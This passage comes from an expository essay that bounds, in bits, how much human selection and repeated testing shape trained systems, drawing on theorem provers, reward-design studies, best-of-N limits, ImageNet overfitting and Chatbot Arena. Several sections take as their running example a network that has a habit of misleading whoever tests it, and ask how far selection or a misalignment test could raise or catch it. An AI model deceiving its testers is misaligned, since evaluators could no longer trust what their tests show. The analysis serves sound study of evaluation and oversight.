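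A successor from the University of Tokyo and the research institute RIKEN uses the human theorems in a similar way. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) start from three axioms of logic and one rule of inference. Unlike Minimo, their program keeps a library of theorems for use in later proofs. No person rates the theorems. The program discards those that are special cases of others, then ranks the rest by its estimated success rate at proving them again, lowest first. After m successes in n attempts, the estimate is (m + 1)/(n + 2).

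The program discovered tens of thousands of theorems and put 38 in its library. Its discoveries covered 30% of the 30 Kleene problems listed for Minimo. Ota and colleagues say they used these problems only for evaluation. They don't explain some of their settings, such as adding 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and finally 0 theorems to the library in successive generations. Earlier scores on the Kleene problems could have unintentionally influenced these choices. The influence would be small, because a score out of 30 has only 31 possible values and so contains less than five bits of information.

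Opinions about the theorems seem to have mattered more. Of Minimo's conjectures in group theory, the one with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity, the element that leaves any other unchanged when multiplied by it. This is true and takes nine steps to prove, but no mathematician would care about it. Poesia and colleagues complained that Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer, and they suggested looking for a way to measure how useful or interesting a conjecture is.

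Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) have since added a usefulness test to Minimo's loop in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*. The test checks whether later proofs reuse a theorem and whether the theorem makes proofs more likely. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) likewise object that self-play provers built on large language models tend to produce conjectures that are artificially complex and far from fundamental. They propose a measure of how diverse the conjectures are and a way of generating conjectures that increases this diversity.

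In both cases people looked at what a system produced, found it pointless, and changed how it chooses what to train on. They expressed their judgment as a general rule that a program then applies to every theorem. Preferring theorems that other proofs can use also reflects fairly little human taste, and a mathematician with very different interests might well write the same rule. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) brings in much more human taste, because it uses a large language model trained on human text to help evolve the measure of interestingness.

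### Video games and simulated control

Video games and simulators supply a score automatically, much as Go does, but settings that suit one may fail on another. DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015, learned 49 Atari games from screen images. Its developers chose the settings through an informal search on five of the games, including Pong and Breakout, then used them unchanged on the other 44. *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) similarly describes tuning a comparison program on five goal positions in a simulated task and using the resulting settings for all the others.

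Tuning on a few games limits what the settings can absorb from the rest. What it doesn't limit is the influence of the scale. A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and trivial in another, so researchers usually convert the points into a human-normalised score:

(agent's points − points from random play) / (human player's points − points from random play)

An agent that plays at random scores 0%, and one that matches the human player scores 100%. Within a single game the conversion can't change which of two agents is better. It can do so in an average over many games. Suppose the human player beat random play by 10 points in one game and by 1,000 in another. An agent that improves by 10 points gains 100 percentage points in the first game and one in the second. Developers who keep the settings with the highest average will therefore favour settings that suit games in which the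 human gained little. The human player's weak spots then have a slight effect on the agent, even though it never trained on anything the human did. (The median over games is less sensitive to this.)

Developers can also avoid tuning for each task. Dreamer is a family of programs that learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and then practise inside its predictions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, recommends searching over three settings for each new task, with four values for the first, four for the second and two for the third. Choosing among these 32 combinations could put up to five bits of information about the task into the agent. The third version, DreamerV3, removes this search. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it uses the same settings on every benchmark, whether the input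 is images or joint positions and whether the world is 2D or 3D.

People still had to find that set of values, and they have revised it over time, presumably after looking at benchmark results. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the values from an early account of DreamerV3, and *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) copies those of the later official program. In the later list, the memory of past experience grew from one million to five million steps, a single learning rate of 0.00004 replaced separate rates of 0.0001 and 0.00003, and the weight on one part of the world model's error doubled. Each list applies to all tasks, so people tune the values for the whole collection rather than for each task. Values that work on so many different tasks can't contain much information about any one of them, which was also true of the settings that AlphaZero used for three board games.

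Other researchers sometimes change the settings. *DreamSmooth* (2023) lists different model sizes and amounts of training for different domains, with a small network for Atari and an extra-large one for Crafter, a survival game. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) describes a new search over four DreamerV3 settings for drone navigation. The researchers kept the values with the lowest prediction error and found that one configuration could serve all their simulated environments. None of these searches required anyone to judge the agent's behavior.

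### Watching, editing and training again

For many simulated tasks, people have to write the reward function. They usually do this by trial and error. They write a function, train an agent with it, look at the result, then edit the function and train again. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

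Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they did it. The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it.

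Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Half of them changed the reward at least once after naming an error they had noticed. One realised that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent incurred it on the way back to the water. Others were less systematic, and one chose to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the states.

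In 16 of 30 cases, the best behaviour under the participant's final reward function differed from the intended behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Under one participant's reward function, the best behaviour was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. The positions changed at random with each new agent, so participants who got easy layouts may have been satisfied with a reward function that fails in hard ones.

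Revising also led people away from good solutions. In Booth and colleagues' study, 22 participants tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had also tried another function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes for one that produced 1,031 with the same algorithm. Participants had chosen their own algorithms and settings, and their final reward may have looked better with those. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, and changing a single setting of the learning algorithm produced an almost unrelated ranking. An engineer who adjusts a reward while watching one agent is partly fitting it to that agent's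 algorithm.

These results come from one toy task and one-hour sessions, so the percentages may not carry over to real projects. But real projects use the same cycle, which can bring in more human judgment than a test score does. A score only helps to choose among existing candidates, and keeping the best of ten networks supplies at most 3.3 bits of information. Someone who dislikes what they see and edits the code creates a new candidate, and can put anything they know into it. Specifying one of the 5,196 reward functions takes about 12.3 bits, even though they allow only nine values for each of the four numbers. Participants could also write reward functions outside that list, and one submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. Reward functions for real robots can have many more terms.

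An edited reward also becomes part of the training target. If an engineer adds a penalty for loitering by the water, the inner loop applies it at every step of every later episode. The complaint about pointless theorems had a similar effect once researchers turned it into a rule for choosing what to train on.

These figures are upper limits. When each agent trains from scratch, only the last version of the reward shapes the final agent, so the bits from successive edits don't simply add up. Many edits also contain little personal judgment. Anyone who wanted the agent fed might have reduced the penalty that kept it from returning to the water, whatever their other preferences. By contrast, an engineer who adds a penalty for jerky steps because a robot's walk looks ugly has put a preference into the training target, and a colleague with different taste would have trained the robot to walk differently.

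## How many bits can choosing among trained systems carry?

People can put their judgment into a system by training several candidates and keeping the one they like best. With N candidates, this choice carries at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two candidates, three for eight and ten for 1,024. The limit doesn't depend on how much the judge knows, so an expert who studies eight networks for a month still conveys at most three bits by choosing one.

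The choice often carries less than that. A pass/fail verdict carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If a share q of candidates pass, a verdict carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This comes to 0.47 when 90% pass, because anyone could have guessed most of the verdicts. Accidents lower the figure too. Suppose a judge has a clear favourite among eight networks, and each of the eight was equally likely to be that favourite. Half the time, though, she loses track and picks at random. Her pick then carries about 0.78 bits about her favourite instead of three.

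Only some of the bits in a choice concern human judgment. Suppose a team trains 16 Go networks, has them play each other, keeps the best two and asks a strong player which of those has the nicer style. Picking one network out of 16 takes four bits, but the player chose between only two, so at most one of the four bits is about her taste. In general, the amount of information a choice carries about her opinions is the mutual information between the two. With N candidates, it can't exceed log₂ N bits, and it is zero if the team would have kept the same network whatever she thought. If nobody consulted her while training the candidates, the finished network can't contain more information about her opinions than the choice did.

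### How much can selection raise the odds of something rare?

Take any property that a trained network either has or lacks, such as a habit of misleading whoever tests it, and let p be the chance that a single training run produces it. Train N networks independently and keep one. The winner then has the property with a chance of at most N·p, whatever rule you use to choose. The proof is short:

1. The winner is one of the N candidates, so it can have the property only if at least one candidate has it.
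2. Each candidate has the property with chance p.
3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is N·p.

Ten bits of choice (N = 1,024) can therefore raise the chance of a one-in-a-million property to at most about one in a thousand, and each further bit can at most double that chance. Even a judge who wants the property and recognises it perfectly cannot exceed this limit, though she comes very close to it when p is small. If a judge's preferences are unrelated to the property, its chance stays at p however many networks she looks at.

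People often don't fix the number of candidates in advance, and instead keep trying until one passes. The limit then depends on the pass rate instead of N. If a share q of systems pass, knowing that a system passed can raise the chance that it has any given property by a factor of at most 1/q. In MacDermott's example of the misalignment test, 18 of every 100 systems pass, so the factor is at most 5.6. The test could therefore have raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to at most 56%, and it raised it to 50%.

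In this example, the base-2 logarithm of 1/q is about 2.5 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes this kind of count as a general measure of how strongly a process selects, based on how improbable it would be to get an equally good result by picking at random.

The N·p limit is useful only if p is known, and nobody knows p for the worrying properties. A team that trains 1,000 networks and never sees the property can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. With 1,024 candidates, N·p could then be as high as 3, which rules out nothing. The limit also doesn't restrict what the inner loop produces by itself. If half of all training runs produce a network that misleads its testers, a single run has a 50% chance of producing one without any selection.

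### The best-of-N formula

N·p is a worst case, since it allows for the one property that selection favours most. To measure how far selection shifts the outcome on average, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x))

Here p(x) is the chance that one training run produces system x, and q(x) is the chance that x is the system selected. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which selection made x more likely, and the formula averages the logarithm of that factor over the selected systems. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

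When a judge keeps the best of N by some fixed ranking, the divergence is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula, we give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of all possible training runs whose result the judge would like less. A single run is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of N candidates falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so selection multiplies the probability of landing near u by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives the formula.

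For N = 16, the formula gives about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, compared with 4 bits for log₂ 16. Selection makes an outcome 16 times as likely only at the very top of the scale. The factor is about 6.4 at a rank of 0.94, where the average winner lies, and at 0.8 selection makes the outcome less likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family of limits that connects the 2.6-bit and 4-bit figures. Each limit has an order α, and a higher α gives more weight to the outcomes that selection favours most. For N = 16, the limit is 2.6 bits as α approaches 1, 3.0 bits at α = 2 and 3.6 bits at α = 10, and it tends to 4 bits as α grows.

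If each of the 16 networks was equally likely to be the judge's favourite, someone who sees all 16 and her pick learns four bits about her taste. Someone who sees only the winner learns at most 2.6 bits, because they don't know which networks it beat. A released system likewise carries less information about the judge's taste than the full set of candidates and her pick, because it doesn't include the losing candidates.

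| Candidates (N) | Most bits in the choice | Limit on KL divergence (bits) | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million property | Most often that the winner can beat a fresh candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 in a million | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 4 in a million | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 16 in a million | 94% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.6 | About 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 14.4 | About 6 in 100 | More than 99.9% |

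The last column comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the best of N beats a fresh candidate, by the judge's own ranking, at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The paper also proves that the KL formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. When N is large, choosing the best of N gives the better output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, which is one bit. The formula would allow 2.6 bits at N = 16.

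The formula is nearly exact when each outcome is so rare that the same one almost never appears twice among the N candidates. This is true of trained networks if we count every difference in their weights. If we care only whether a Go network attacks or defends, there are two outcomes, and when they start out equally likely, choosing among even a thousand candidates can carry at most one bit.

Selection adds information slowly as the number of candidates grows. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which is about choosing among a language model's answers, reports that reinforcement learning could typically move a summarising model about 10 nats from its starting point before the results people really wanted began to get worse. Choosing the best of N answers would need around 60,000 candidates to move it as far. Sampling that many answers is expensive but possible, whereas nobody is going to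 train 60,000 large networks and have a person look through them.

### When each result shapes the next attempt

Engineers usually let their verdict on one system influence how they build the next, so the candidates are no longer independent draws from one process. The counting argument still works if we count verdicts instead of candidates.

Suppose it takes k bits to write down all the judge's answers. Ten yes/no answers, for example, take ten bits. There are then at most 2^k possible records of her answers. Now suppose an actor replaces the judge and reads one of these records aloud, ignoring the systems. The engineers respond to the answers as they would if the judge had given them, and the final system has the property with some probability. Let p\* be the highest such probability over all possible records.

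With the real judge, one of these records turns out to be what she says. The final system can have the property only if the actor, reading that same record, would have led the engineers to a system that has it (given the same random numbers in training). There are at most 2^k records and each contributes a chance of at most p\*, so

chance of the property ≤ 2^k · p\*.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) for a related problem, in which analysts test successive ideas on the same held-out data and end up fitting its chance patterns. Their theorem allows any kind of bad outcome, so it applies here unchanged. Picking one of N candidates at the end is the special case with a single answer of log₂ N bits.

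The adaptive limit is weaker than it looks, because p\* can be much larger than p. Suppose the judge likes networks that explain their moves confidently, and she says so five times in a row. By then the engineers are designing networks to give confident explanations. This change might raise the chance that a training run produces a habit of misleading people from one in a million to one in a hundred. An actor who read out the same five answers would have led the engineers to the same design, so p\* is at least 1%, and with ten bits of answers the limit is above 100%.

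The factor 2^k also grows so quickly that the limit soon stops being useful. Twenty yes/no answers give a factor of about a million, so the limit would allow a one-in-a-million property to appear every time. A project with a few hundred answers is far past the point where the limit rules out anything of interest. The answers may still have little real influence on a particular property, since most have little to do with it, but counting them can't establish that.

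Dwork and colleagues warn that the limit fails for rare events if it is based on the average information in the answers, which is lower when the answers are predictable. If the answers carry one bit of mutual information on average, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can still rise to as much as 2.5%. For example, a judge could say nothing 39 times out of 40 and give a 20-bit instruction the other time. Her answers would carry less than one bit on average, but 20 bits are enough to identify a one-in-a-million system. Dwork and colleagues therefore use max-information, which depends on the most revealing answer instead of the average one and adds up over successive steps.

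Mutual information is enough for questions about averages. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that it bounds the average error that selection introduces, even if nobody can describe how the analyst selects, and that the information from successive rounds can be added. It can therefore be used to study how much a lab's taste affects its systems in general, but anyone worried about a rare and dangerous property has to count the possible answers.

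All this assumes that the judge picks from a fixed list of options. Someone who watches an agent and then rewrites its code has no such list, so we have to measure the edit by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Choosing one of three learning rates takes 1.6 bits. A new 60-character line of code takes up to 394 bits if each character can be any of the 95 on a keyboard. A good compression scheme would need far fewer, since most strings of characters aren't working code. But we have to fix the scheme before seeing the edit, because otherwise we could give the label "1" to whatever the engineer wrote and count it as a single bit.

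Even a compressed line of code usually takes more bits than the limit allows. But when every run starts from scratch, only the final code and settings count, so their length plus the bits used to choose which run to keep is a second cap on the total. A project with a thousand discarded edits may end with a design that takes a few lines to describe. Researchers have estimated such lengths for published models.

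### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero in bits

Chen and colleagues described tuning six AlphaGo settings with five values each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. Picking one takes about 13.9 bits. Testing them all at 6.7 hours each would have taken about 12 years, while varying one setting at a time took 30 tests. Both methods end with one combination out of 15,625, so the shorter search could put just as many bits into the program, although testing every combination would have led to a better choice.

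AlphaGo Zero's checkpoint gate produced many more bits. The three-day run had about 700 checkpoints, so the verdicts carry at most about 700 bits, and probably far fewer. Silver and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints passed, but if one in ten did, the total would be at most about 330 bits. Their 40-day run had 3.1 million training steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so it produced about 3,100 verdicts.

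The verdicts mattered because the network that passed generated the next training games. If the team had trained without a gate and picked one of the 700 checkpoints at the end, the choice would have carried about 9.5 bits. Judging the same number of checkpoints during training can therefore carry some 70 times as much information as judging them afterwards.

Both choices depended on who won games of Go, so neither the 13.9 bits nor the 700 bits measure human preference. If a strong player had instead judged each of the 700 checkpoints by taste, up to 700 bits of her taste could have gone into the run. A handful of human game records could contain more than that, but 700 bits would still have been too many for the adaptive limit, since 2⁷⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹⁰.

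The inner loop took in far more information than the gate. The winners of the three-day run's self-play games alone could supply up to 4.9 million bits, 7,000 times as many as the gate. The search probabilities for each position added more.

### Why a few bits can matter so much

Choosing between two books takes one bit, however long the books are. Choosing between two trained networks also takes one bit, however different the networks are. The inner loop, not the judge, built both networks and gave them all their abilities.

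Someone who chooses between two models that fit the data equally well supplies only one bit, but that bit can greatly change the forecast. In a standard epidemic model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data can determine only that one number. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits them exactly as well as one with β = 1.2 and D = 1, since both grow by 0.2 per day. But the first will have about 30% of the population infected at its peak and the second about 1.5%, a twentyfold difference.

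In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this kind of epidemic model as an introductory example, then look for the same problem in large networks. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models can still behave very differently on other data.

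Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Picking one of the 50 takes 5.6 bits. If the scores follow a bell curve, the copy picked for its accuracy on pixelated images would score about 25% on them, while a copy picked for its accuracy on ordinary photographs would score near the 19.7% average.

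Other tests by D'Amour and colleagues come closer to human values. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they linked professions with men or women, and the correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT learns from human text, but the same thing could happen in training without human data wherever a test doesn't measure some behavior. When candidates tie on the official test, somebody still has to pick one. A colleague's impression of a demo may decide which, and so determine every trait the test didn't measure.

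How much a choice achieves depends on the options. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random, so they contained no information about which answers were right. They used two saved versions of the model, one from the end of its first training stage and one from early in the second stage, which used more carefully selected data. Both versions got the same recorded answers and the same random rewards in 16 paired runs.

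The later version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run reached 80%. The earlier version started at 2.5%, and its best run reached 9.5%. Keeping the best of 16 runs takes four bits in either case, but the best run gained 66 points with the later version and seven with the earlier one. The ability to do arithmetic must have come mostly from the model's previous training, because neither the rewards nor the choice of a run could have supplied it. Selection based on human preferences can also have a large effect with few bits. OpenAI found that people liked the results significantly more when it kept the best of just four answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, even though this shifts the model's answers by less than one bit.

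A choice can also achieve almost nothing. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 networks with different settings for each of several biology tasks, then ranked them on validation data and again on data like those they would be used on. The two rankings agreed fairly well on tasks that involve predicting the properties of small molecules, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.77, but on two protein tasks the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10. Choosing one network out of 48 still takes up to 5.6 bits, but on the protein tasks those bits carried almost no information about which network would work best in use, and the chosen network ranked new proteins hardly better than a randomly picked one did. In one of these tasks, this happened because every protein in the validation data was less fit than every protein in the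 final test, so the validation scores couldn't show which networks would extrapolate well.

Larger networks may leave less to choose from. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differ only in their seed by measuring the KL divergence between their predictions of the next word or word fragment. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike and then moved sharply apart. They slowly came together again in larger models, but never in smaller ones. Models also agreed sooner and more reliably about common words than about rare ones. An average over everyday text can easily miss a difference that shows up only in unusual situations. The larger image networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast photographs as on ordinary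 ones.

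## How has the leak from repeated testing been measured and limited?

Machine-learning researchers have reason to measure how much information leaks from tests into models, because the leak can make their published scores wrong. A held-out test set gives a fair score to a model whose developers have never looked at the test data. But researchers often test a model, change its design in response and test again on the same data, and other teams copy the settings that scored well. Over the years, these choices gradually fit the field's models to the test set, even though no training algorithm uses it. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis, where "adaptive" means that later questions depend on earlier answers.

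Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst to show how bad the problem can get. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a held-out set. The analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and built a classifier that combined them by vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, because the analyst had used that set both to pick the numbers and to grade the result.

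In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) summarise how fast errors from repeated testing can grow. If a team fixes t models in advance and tests them on N examples, the largest error due to chance grows roughly as √(log t / N). If the team can use earlier scores to choose each new model, the error can grow as √(t/N). For 10,000 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 3 percentage points in the first case and 100 in the second. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, so in theory this error could make its test scores worthless.

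### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang found a much lower ceiling by measuring the length of a model's description instead of counting the models people have tested. They imagine a referee who knew everything humanity knew when the test set was created, then slept until now, like Rip van Winkle. Researchers send him a message explaining how to train their model. The model's description length, k, is the number of bits in the shortest message that lets him reproduce the result.

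The referee knows nothing about the test set, so it might as well have come into existence after he read the message. There are at most 2^k messages of k bits, and therefore at most 2^k models that he could build from them. The same kind of counting limited what a judge's answers can do. For one model fixed in advance, with a true error rate of p, the chance that its test error comes out too low by ε or more is at most exp(−Nε²/(2p(1 − p))). Multiplying by the number of messages and solving for ε gives a ceiling on the true error:

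p ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N)

C is the maximum message length (5,000 bits), δ is the chance that the ceiling fails (5%), and N is the number of test images (50,000 for ImageNet). Since p appears on both sides, Arora and Zhang solve for the value that makes the two sides equal.

The message doesn't include the network's millions of weights, because the referee can start from his own random weights and train on the public training images. A team that trained 1,000 copies and published a lucky one would have to tell him which random seed to use, adding about ten bits to the message.

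Arora and Zhang wrote such messages for two image networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They give the layers, the starting weights, the way to crop and recolour the images, the training schedule and the testing procedure. The authors counted the bits as follows:

- A standard layer takes 4 bits, because the referee knows a list of ten types. Its settings, such as its size, take extra.
- English text takes either 1 bit per character, since English is so predictable, or 10 bits per word. The second figure assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, the size of the one used in aircraft maintenance manuals.
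- Ideas that are older than the test set need only a mention, such as "Train with momentum 0.9".
- Newer ideas need a full explanation. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, is a formula with seven quantities, five operations and twelve connections between them. It takes 60 bits to list the connections and 33 to say what the operations and the one constant are, so Arora and Zhang round the total to 100.

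They also considered whether the referee is allowed to know about AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the current wave of deep learning. AlexNet's makers had to submit their paper before that contest began, so the 2012 test images may have had no influence on its methods. The ranges in the table come from the two ways of counting English. An answer counts as an error if the correct label isn't among the network's five best guesses.

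| Network | Referee knows AlexNet? | Description length (bits) | Test error | Ceiling on true error | Most that overfitting could hide (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 426–556 | 4.49% | 7.39–7.89% | 2.9–3.4 |
| ResNet-152 | No | 729–1,032 | 4.49% | 8.49–9.49% | 4.0–5.0 |
| DenseNet-264 | Yes | 362–454 | 5.29% | 8.08–8.47% | 2.8–3.2 |
| DenseNet-264 | No | 741–980 | 5.29% | 9.55–10.35% | 4.3–5.1 |

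Everything researchers added to these designs after the test set appeared fits into roughly 400 to 1,000 bits, however many thousands of experiments they ran and discarded. The amount of information about the test images must be smaller still, since most of those bits describe ideas that would work on any photographs. The counting rules are debatable, but they don't change the limit on overfitting much, because doubling k raises it by only about half.

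### What fresh test data showed

To measure how much overfitting had actually happened, rather than the most that could have, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new photographs from the same larger collection as the original set. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with upload dates similar to the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested published models from about a decade of research.

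Every model reported in detail did worse on the new images. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the oldest type's from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. The rest had to come from overfitting to the old test images or from some difference between the old and new photographs.

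If overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them for longer on the same test. Recht and colleagues found the opposite:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

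Differences in the photographs seem to explain most of the fall in accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers agreed that each photograph showed the object it was labeled with. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they chose new photographs to match the agreement rates of the original ImageNet test, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the photographs with the highest agreement. The way they filtered photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, far more than anyone has shown years of reusing the test to have done.

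This design can't exclude overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. On the matched ImageNet photographs, accuracy with five guesses allowed fell by an average of 8.2 points, while Arora and Zhang's ceiling allows at most about 5 points of overfitting for the two networks they studied. If the other networks have similarly short descriptions, overfitting could explain only part of the fall.

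Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Entrants who had overfitted to the public part would do worse on the private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

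Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting to the public scores in most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost the same. Among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public scores, the two scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest contests, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, but they had either very small test sets (one had only 90 public examples, and another drew its data from seven people) or a public-private split that wasn't properly random. Small gaps were still more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

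Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tested for overfitting without collecting new photographs. They shifted the original ones slightly in ways that fooled a network, then corrected the error rate for having chosen hard cases. If the network hasn't overfitted to the photographs, the corrected rate should match its error rate on the originals. Their method detected overfitting to the training images, as it should, but none to the ImageNet test images in the two types of network they checked.

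### Why the leak was small

Researchers may learn little from each test. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best will learn from most tests only that it didn't. Arora and Zhang mention a related suggestion, that researchers tend to draw on papers from the last year or two, so what earlier teams learned from the test gradually falls out of use.

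Repeated testing may also leak less because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 18% of the images, and chance typically separates their scores by about 0.4 points on a test of 10,000 images. If exactly one is right on only 2% of the images, that difference falls to about 0.14 points, so picking the higher scorer benefits less from chance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) develops this explanation, though Arora and Zhang object that its calculation relies on an assumption about mistakes on hard examples that is difficult to check. Recht and colleagues found that many networks made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, but they had little evidence for preferring one explanation to another.

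More recent work mostly agrees that the leak is small, with exceptions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how further tuning in automatic searches can improve the validation score but select a setting that does worse on new data. About 60% of the searches showed no such effect, but the rest did. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes its authors as deeply surprised that so much reuse did so little harm in the ImageNet and Kaggle results.

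### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Kaggle's private scores prevent a problem that can affect language-model leaderboards, where a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical method similar to Elo turns the votes into scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

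To measure how much luck contributes, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. This gap is unsurprising because each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the better score would rank four places higher than if it had published the other. If every copy has the same margin of error, and it is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

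The versions a company tests normally differ from one another, so some of the gain from picking the best is real. Two versions of a larger model, both promising in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated picking the best version, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

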